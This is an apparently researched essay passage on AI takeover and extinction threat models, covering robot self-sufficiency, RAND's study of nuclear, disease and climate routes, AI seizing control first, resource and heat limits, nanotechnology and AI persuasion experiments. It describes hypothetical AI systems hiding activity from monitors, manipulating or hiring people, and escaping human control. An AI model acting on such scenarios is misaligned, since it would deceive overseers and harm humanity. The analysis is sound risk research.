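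In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee describes practical obstacles that even an AI with a trillion dollars would face. A large factory needs a permit, local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory is for, and workers would talk about the project. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. These are strong objections to a secret build-up, but they don't apply if people openly build the robots and factories because they want the products.

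For that reason, some of Lee's readers proposed deliberately keeping AI dependent on human workers. One suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and other robots. Another preferred to require one on-site operator for every ten repair robots and to prohibit controlling the robots over the internet. The first replied that inspectors could easily see whether a robot had capable hands but not whether it had a hidden wireless connection. Either rule would reduce the profit that Cotra expects to drive automation, and countries that refused to adopt it would gain an advantage.

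AI could become self-sufficient and still be under human control. Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at 2.5%, and the chance of unrecoverable loss of control by then at 0.5%.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and another of how many humanoids manufacturers make. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would help show whether the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows, or something more fundamental. She would expect AI systems to take longer to become self-sufficient through robots if progress stopped in general-purpose robotics, which lets one system handle many tasks and small changes in its surroundings.

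Lee would watch how many humanoids there are and what they can do, but above all their price and how easily people can repair them. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread rapidly, even with poor hands, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He wouldn't learn much from production alone at present. Denain and Rivière find that it has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and that most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

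The measurement Cotra most wants is a map of the whole AI supply chain that shows which steps people do and which machines do. Researchers could use it to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI population, and track that number from year to year. She would count any kind of automation as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would not. If specialised robots spread quickly while manufacturers made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

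## Whether AI systems could kill everyone

AI systems that could outlive humanity would still need a way to kill everyone. People live on six continents and thousands of islands, and many of them could survive without electricity or computers. An AI would have to reach nearly all of them.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill everyone. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer explains their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as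 success. They doubted that estimates of extinction probability were much use to governments, so they instead worked through how AI might exploit three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

The word "conclusively" makes their hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario could be possible, and even worrying, without being conclusive. Three researchers might also miss a plan that a far more capable system would find. But people can at least check specific scenarios, which are scarce. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction.

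### Why extinction is a much higher bar than catastrophe

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the numbers look like this:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
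| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Every outcome in the table would be the worst disaster in history, but by Vermeer's estimate none would necessarily mean extinction. To reduce humanity to 4,000 survivors, an attacker could miss only about one person in two million.

For a disease, the arithmetic also holds only if everyone catches it. If 5% of people avoided infection, about 410 million would survive, however lethal the disease was. Reaching isolated people would therefore cause many more deaths than raising lethality from 99% to 99.99%.

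Survivors might not recover, though. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, and many of them wouldn't know how to grow food. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes passages in which the RAND study warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and that an attacker might combine several methods so that no single one had to kill everybody.

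Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that claims about extinction need a separate argument from claims about other disasters. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the harm and why no group would survive and adapt. Evidence that AI could badly disrupt the world supports only the beginning of that argument.

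### Nuclear war

According to Vermeer, humanity would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, of which nine countries own more than 12,000. There are too few to hit everyone directly or to make all the world's farmland radioactive. Even the most damaging use of them would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. He still expects the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to be cataclysmic.

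The study also considers how AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. AI could also deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data, or break into nuclear control systems if their safeguards were weak. The Los Angeles Times reports the study's conclusion that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain or AI gained unauthorised access.

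The reassurance about nuclear war depends on the safeguards and on the claim that some people would survive, and either could fail without the other. Governments could weaken the safeguards within a few years. Whether anyone would survive depends mostly on the number of warheads, which better AI wouldn't change unless an arms race with automated factories produced many more.

A more recent study in the medical journal *The Lancet* is less reassuring. It treats both nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The article also quotes a warning that either would "inflict an apocalypse on humanity", which could also describe a disaster with many survivors.

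### Disease and deliberate climate change

The RAND team took disease more seriously. Natural plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without ending human society, but Vermeer and his colleagues thought engineered disease could probably be almost totally lethal and that AI could help it spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle they found was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill those people too. They couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

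Somebody or something would also have to do the physical work. According to the study, an AI would probably need either human helpers or generally capable robots. The Los Angeles Times notes that people direct the attack it describes, and no AI acts on its own.

The team thinks that speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that releasing enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it and its purpose from international monitors, which would be at least as hard as hiding any other large industry.

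The Sociable quotes the team's description of this scenario as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team also acknowledged that AI's role in it is unclear. The findings therefore support the hypothesis less strongly than Vermeer's article suggests in its subtitle, which says a little maths shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy". Of the three threats, the team could dismiss only nuclear war. It couldn't settle the question for disease, and for climate change it found a way to kill everyone but no clear reason why AI would be the one to do it.

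### The four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people.

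The last requirement is that the AI be self-sufficient, or at least able to keep itself running until it had killed everyone, because it would still have to deal with isolated communities once society began to collapse.

An AI would need many human helpers at the start if robots were poor, but few or none if robots could do the work. The same robots might give it control of physical systems and let it survive without people, so progress in robotics could satisfy two of the requirements and weaken a third. The four requirements can therefore seem to offer more protection than they do, because they could all be met together.

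Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. But he opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. Most of these measures would also help against human attackers.

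### Whether advice becomes laboratory skill

Until robots can do skilled laboratory work, an AI trying to use disease as a weapon would need people to do that work. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, contain a great deal of biological knowledge. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Those questions did not test whether an untrained person could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

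In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. The researchers trained everyone in safety but gave no technical guidance, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

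The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. This difference is too small to mean anything, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting people's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

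Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

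The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so even the participants who succeeded didn't show they could complete a whole project unaided.

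The same generation of models made a much larger difference in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to answer biosecurity questions. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on several of the tests. They often did worse than the AI alone, so they evidently did not make full use of it.

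The gap between the two studies may reflect bad advice from the models as well as the participants' lack of tacit knowledge. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice, so the trial probably understates how much AI could help a novice now, but only another laboratory trial could show by how much.

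Experienced researchers also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, though they use it a great deal, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

The novice trial is better evidence about misuse than about AI acting for itself. An AI with money and persuasive skill could look for experts instead of teaching beginners, though experts would be more likely to realise what they were helping to make. The trial doesn't test either possibility, or the much larger step from laboratory work to killing everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives some idea of the size of that step. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused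 outbreak would be about twice as likely. That would be a serious increase in the danger, but most outbreaks come nowhere near ending humanity.

### Whether control would come first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness non-profit, replied to the RAND study a month later. It praised RAND for concentrating on what AI could do, but saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three threats RAND had chosen. Its main objection was that the study had the order of events wrong. Conquerors, it argued, rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength that people stop resisting. An AI that had gained control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

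The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands. The country had nine million inhabitants, so that is about one death for every 8,000. The comparison makes conquest look easier than it was, because Germany had already invaded and fought the Dutch army for days before the bombing. The surrender gave Germany control of a government, which is the second of the four outcomes, but that control wasn't irreversible, since Allied forces freed the country five years later.

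RAND's study is about the fourth outcome, in which humans go extinct and the AI systems survive at least long enough to kill everyone. The Observatory mainly discusses the second and third outcomes, with extinction as a possible consequence. Both could therefore be right, because killing everyone may be extremely difficult as a way to take power but quite feasible for an AI that already has it.

Control that people couldn't reverse would remove most of the obstacles RAND found. An AI that commanded the inspectors wouldn't have to hide chemical plants from them. It could spend decades searching for isolated communities, and force people to work instead of persuading them. It would still need the aim of killing everyone, and it would have to become self-sufficient before the last workers it needed died, but it would have plenty of time to build machines to replace them.

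This makes RAND's finding much less reassuring about the long run. But it doesn't show that an AI could get control in the first place. The Observatory suggests an AI might do so by manipulating people's beliefs or hiring them with stolen money. One reader complained that the reply had changed the question, since RAND had set out to study ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but anyone who uses the study to argue that AI can't cause extinction also needs a reason to think people would keep control.

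An AI that already had control might cause human extinction without intending to. Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, but they all involve weapons or deliberate sabotage of the climate. An industry that nobody could stop might kill people as a side effect of its growth.

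## Using up the matter and habitat that people live on

An AI system with no wish to harm anyone could still cause human extinction by using up something people need. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of ...". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and responds to a later version of this argument about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In that version, leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips, because the AI could have made paperclips from their atoms.

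In an online message titled *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Billy Brown (1999) wrote that he couldn't see a superintelligence caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Nick Bostrom answered that if the AI would be even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead.

The sentence about atoms combines a literal claim, that human bodies are useful raw material, with a broader one, that people depend on land, water, air and energy that an AI might want for something else. Calculations lead to very different conclusions about the two claims.

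### Bodies as raw material

All the people in the world together weigh about 0.43 billion tonnes, according to Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. The world's mines, quarries, wells, farms and forests supply about 106 billion tonnes of material a year, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024). So

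0.43 ÷ 106 ≈ 0.4%

and the whole of humanity weighs as much as a day and a half of ordinary extraction. If an automated industry extracted 64 times as much, it would be about half an hour's worth.

Human bodies are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, none of which is scarce. The carbon in the atmosphere, which an industry could collect without fighting anyone, weighs more than 10,000 times as much as the carbon in all human bodies. Used as fuel, all those bodies would supply roughly three days of the world's present energy use.

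An AI that cared only about material would have to weigh the value of the matter in human bodies against the effort of collecting it. People are scattered across the planet and would resist, so the AI would do better to use other sources first, such as ore, unless collecting bodies took almost no effort. It might eventually use the bodies too, after it had used nearly everything else within reach, but people would have lost anywhere to live long before then.

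People have killed animals for their bodies on a huge scale. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that commercial fishing and whaling have reduced the total weight of fish and marine mammals in the upper ocean by at least 40% since 1850. But whalers wanted oil and meat they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and one humpback weighs about 30 tonnes. An AI that could run mines and chemical plants would have no similar reason to want human bodies.

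### Infrastructure profusion

The broader claim is closer to what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI converts its surroundings into whatever serves its goal. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computers to work on it. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the example for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes people in Bostrom's argument as either made of resources or reliant on them. In the Riemann example, people die because the AI uses up resources they rely on.

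Bostrom argues that giving the AI a modest goal, such as making ten paperclips, might not stop it from using up resources, because it can never be completely certain that it has made ten. It might have miscounted, or its cameras might be faulty. If nothing else matters to it, checking again is always slightly better than stopping, so it could keep building equipment to check. Telling it to stop at 95% certainty might not help, because it might not reach 95% in a way that people would recognise as sensible. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of these arguments, since outlandish possibilities might or might not become likely once such an AI exists.

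Bostrom's reply holds for an agent that would use up any amount of the planet for any gain in certainty, however small, but it doesn't show that developers would build such an agent. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book (2014), lists kinds of goals that would make large infrastructure investments less attractive, including risk-averse goals, goals with short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to achieve. One member of the group objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. That is a good reason to expect companies to avoid such designs, but the bill wouldn't stop an AI that had its own power stations.

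Grace's notes also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that fears of AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that evolution gave some primates a desire to dominate, and that intelligence does not require it. His argument addresses the fear that AI would want to rule people. But an AI that wanted only more computers, and regarded people as irrelevant, could use up the matter and habitat they live on without any desire to dominate them.

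People could also lose their habitat without any single system having an extreme goal. If thousands of AI-run companies competed to expand, each might seek only slightly more land and power than it had. Human industry has already grown this way, without anyone choosing the overall result as a goal. The International Resource Panel reports that material extraction rose from 30 billion tonnes a year in 1970 to 106 billion, and attributes 90% of land-related biodiversity loss and water stress to farming, forestry and other ways of extracting and processing living material. *The mother of all battles*, an article on threats to human survival, describes a study by Elhacham and colleagues which found that the things people have made, mostly buildings and roads, now weigh about as much as all life on Earth, up from 3% as much in 1900.

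If extraction grew 64-fold, it would reach about 6,800 billion tonnes a year, equivalent to removing a layer of rock and soil nearly two centimetres thick from all the land on Earth. In practice mines would be deep and concentrated, but the figure suggests how quickly an expanding industry could encroach on the places where people live, even if it had no use for their bodies.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel warms the engine, the tyres, the road and the air, and a data centre turns its electricity into warm air. At present this heat hardly affects the global climate, because people use energy at a rate of only about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), including what power stations and engines waste. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of roughly 170,000 terawatts. Clouds, ice and the ground reflect about 30% of it, and the Earth absorbs the remaining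 120,000 or so.

Growth by doubling closes the gap quickly. After six doublings, energy use would be

20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 terawatts

which is about 1.1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If all of it came from sources that add heat, such as nuclear or fossil power, the planet would have to get warmer until it radiated the extra energy into space. The table shows how much, before counting the feedbacks that amplify warming:

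| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Added heat, watts per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 3 | 160 | 0.13% | 0.3 | 0.1°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1.1% | 2.5 | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4.3% | 10 | 3°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 40 | 12°C |

Feedbacks amplify the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. On central estimates of climate sensitivity, these feedbacks multiply the warming by about two and a half, so six doublings would eventually warm the world by about 2°C. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts per square metre, and all the greenhouse gases they have added trap about 3.5. Waste heat after six doublings would therefore have an effect similar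 in size to the present effect of those gases, and would add to it.

Two degrees of extra warming would be a disaster for many people, but it wouldn't cause extinction. After four more doublings, ten in total, the world would be at least 12°C hotter, and feedbacks might more than double that figure. People couldn't survive outdoors in summer in large regions, and the planet might support very few people.

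At 2% growth a year, energy use takes about 35 years to double, so six doublings would take about two centuries. If it doubled every year, as some estimates suggest it could in an automated economy, six doublings would take six years. The oceans heat up slowly and would delay the warming by decades, so industry could grow far beyond what the Earth could tolerate before anyone felt the full effect. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere, waste heat stops when the machines stop, but this helps only if someone is able to stop them.

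An AI might also limit the heat for its own reasons, because a hotter planet makes computers harder to cool. But if its industry could run at 40°C, the AI would have no reason of its own to keep temperatures low enough to grow wheat.

### Solar power and land

Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. If 100 units of sunlight fall on a bright desert, the ground might reflect 35 and absorb 65. A dark solar panel in the same place might absorb 90 and turn 20 of those into electricity, which later becomes heat somewhere else. The panel therefore adds 25 units of heat for 20 units of electricity. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity would add 60 units of heat to generate the same amount. Panels over the ocean would add almost no heat, because the ocean reflects very little sunlight.

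What solar power needs instead is space. A panel of 20% efficiency in a reasonably sunny place produces an average of about 40 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds. Generating 1,280 terawatts this way would take

1,280 × 10¹² ÷ 40 = 32 × 10¹² square metres

or 32 million square kilometres. That is more than three times the area of the Sahara, over a fifth of all land, and about twice the area on which people grow crops. One more doubling would require over two-fifths of the land, and the next would require nearly all of it.

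In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could support, and expect energy to be the limit before raw materials. They suppose that 5% of the sunlight hitting the planet powers humanoid robots that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. They would need 10,000 terawatts, and covering all the Earth's land with today's solar panels would produce only a little over half of that. The rest would require much better panels, or panels at sea or in space. The estimate describes an Earth where powering robots has taken priority over keeping farmland for people.

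Better technology could ease this conflict. Solar panels with 40% efficiency would halve the area needed, and industry could get more useful work out of each watt. But these improvements reduce demand by a fixed factor, while growth keeps doubling it, so two doublings would cancel out a fourfold gain in efficiency.

### The human fragility argument

Heat and lost farmland are only two of the ways an expanding industry could make the Earth unfit for people. Critch and Krueger make a more general case, which they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water and complex food. They also need air pressure, temperature and radiation to stay within narrow limits, and many substances in the air or water would poison them. Machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only with life-support equipment. Many changes to the planet would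 therefore kill people but leave machines working.

Prepotent AI, by definition, would transform the Earth unstoppably. Critch and Krueger don't claim that any particular change would be fatal. Their point is that there are many conditions, and that breaking one is enough. If there were 20 conditions and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be

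1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" compares an arbitrary prepotent AI with an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because AI would start from a planet where people already live and would have to change it greatly to make it uninhabitable. Some of the conditions people need are also very robust. The atmosphere contains over a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. Burning 64 times as much would still take centuries to exhaust the oxygen, and the fuel would run out long before then. Food is much less secure, since it needs land, fresh water and a fairly stable climate all at once. An estimate of the danger would be better based on which condition would fail first than on how many conditions there are.

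Critch and Krueger accept that the outcome depends on how AI is made, since people wouldn't pick a system at random and great care might keep conditions survivable. They mention two conflicting lines of research on dangerous technology. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex systems with closely linked parts should be expected to fail, while research on highly reliable organisations finds that some well-run hazardous systems operate for decades without a disaster. Decades may not be long enough, because people would need safe conditions for as long as the AI existed. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take that risk instead of building highly beneficial AI that people can still stop.

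The argument is persuasive about what would happen if an unstoppable industry grew without regard for people. Because the industry is unstoppable by definition, the argument can't show that any industry would become so. It also supports few conclusions about AI that paid even slight attention to human survival.

### Why AI might leave people room

Keeping people alive would be cheap for a very large industry. Eight billion human bodies running on 100 watts each use 0.8 terawatts. That is about 4% of the world's present energy use, but after six doublings it would be

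0.8 ÷ 1,280 ≈ 0.06%.

Growing the food would take much more power, because plants turn very little of the light they get into food. If indoor farms turned 1% of their electricity into food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, or about 6% of the total. Outdoor farms need little electricity but a lot of land. Even so, an AI that cared about people only a little, or thought it might one day want them for something, could spare the resources to keep them alive.

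Sparing people would take few resources, but that doesn't protect them from an AI that gives them no weight at all. Bostrom pointed out in 1999 that a slight advantage is enough reason to act if nothing counts against it. People routinely destroy anthills to build houses, although moving the house would cost little. They also pay for nature reserves, usually on land that nobody badly wants for anything else. Whether AI systems would have some small concern for people depends on their goals. The energy figures can only show how little concern would be enough to make a difference.

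AI might also trade with people instead of displacing them. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. But the argument assumes that neither can take what the other owns, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on. If a landowner could rent a field to a data centre for $1,000 a year, and the people it feeds could earn only $500 from their labour, they couldn't afford to keep renting it. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because engines had made their work worth less than the cost of keeping them. Unlike horses, people own land and have governments to protect their ownership, so trade would help them as long as AI systems had to respect their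 property and their governments.

A third possibility is that AI would expand into space. To grow a thousandfold, an AI would have to leave the planet anyway, because nearly all the solar system's energy and most of its accessible metal are elsewhere. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Even an AI that planned to move into space would at first have its factories, mines and launch sites on Earth, and expanding them might be the quickest way to reach space. An industry in space could also harm people without touching the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze unless it left a gap for sunlight to get through. The gap would reduce the industry's energy by only one part in two billion, but an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to give up even that.

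### Machines that rebuild matter

Everything so far assumes familiar industry, with mines, factories and power stations, but Yudkowsky's remark about atoms brings to mind machines small enough to take matter apart and rebuild it molecule by molecule. Scientists have disagreed for decades about whether anyone could build them.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would hold reactive molecules in position to bond, and could therefore build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. In his example, if one machine and all its copies each take 1,000 seconds to copy themselves, there are about 68 billion machines after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if their supply of chemicals hadn't run out long before. People came to call the danger of such machines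 consuming all life "grey goo".

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that assemblers couldn't work. His "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms around the place where the bond forms, and there isn't room for that many mechanical "fingers", which are themselves made of atoms. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

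In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that biology can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals, which modern industry depends on. Drexler's design was supposed to work without water, using mechanical positioning to do what a liquid does for enzymes. Smalley didn't believe such chemistry could be made general enough.

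Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves and build intricate things, so Smalley's objections can't rule out all nanotechnology. They are stronger against the dry, diamond-like machinery that Drexler wanted. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict from theory what such systems would achieve, and called for experiments.

In 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal investigated "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny diamond-like machines that an AI might build to kill everyone. Titotal found that research on assembling diamond structures this way consisted mostly of simulations by a small group of people, and that an experimental programme in Britain hadn't succeeded. This is good evidence that no such technology is nearly ready, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable research effort might achieve,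 because only a few people had tried. Even so, simulations of unfamiliar chemistry can contain errors that only laboratory experiments can reveal.

The biological route has progressed faster. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and AI has since made such design much easier. Designed proteins can bind to chosen targets or speed up reactions, but none is a general-purpose factory, and proteins fall apart in the heat and dryness that steel tolerates.

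Even perfect assemblers would be limited by energy and heat. In 2000, Robert Freitas, a researcher who favours Drexler's approach, calculated how quickly self-copying machines could consume all life on Earth. He assumed that they used about 100 million joules for each kilogram they converted. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. Faster ones would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Twenty months is very short compared with the time ordinary industry takes to grow, but much longer than the two days that unlimited doubling suggests.

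If assemblers are impossible, an AI couldn't grow a world-changing industry from a speck of material in a hidden laboratory and would need large factories, which are hard to hide. The calculations about heat and land wouldn't change, because they depend on how much energy an industry uses, not the size of its machines. If assemblers are possible, human bodies would be much easier to take apart, but they would still make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass.

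## Changing what people believe, want and feel

People could stop most of the projects described so far if they noticed in time and agreed to act. AI systems might prevent that by changing people's minds. They could persuade people in conversation, gradually shape the outlook of people who turn to them for advice and company, or alter brains directly with drugs or implants. Researchers have tested persuasion on tens of thousands of people and have begun to study reliance on AI, but nobody has shown that a drug or implant can control what a person thinks.

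### Persuasion in conversation

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models in late 2024 and early 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them of it. On average, a conversation lasted nine minutes and shifted opinion by about nine points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Someone who moved from 30 to 39 on this scale would still disagree with the statement.

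The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. Giving a model information about the listener added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than half the gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

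Unlike those experiments, the four in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants exchanged messages with either an AI system or a person, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

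| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

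The AI won largely by writing faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in a meeting or on the phone, where people can't skim what is said, but the experiments covered only written conversation. Readers were bad at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

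In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a company that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7p. AI increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much.

### From donations to disobedience

The donation experiment is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, because 21p is a very small sacrifice.

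In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested a slightly more demanding act, signing a petition. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

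Different versions of AI were best at changing opinions and at getting people to sign the petition. Focusing on information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. Convincing people and getting them to act therefore seem to be different skills, and a high score in an opinion experiment is weak evidence that AI could get anyone to do something difficult.

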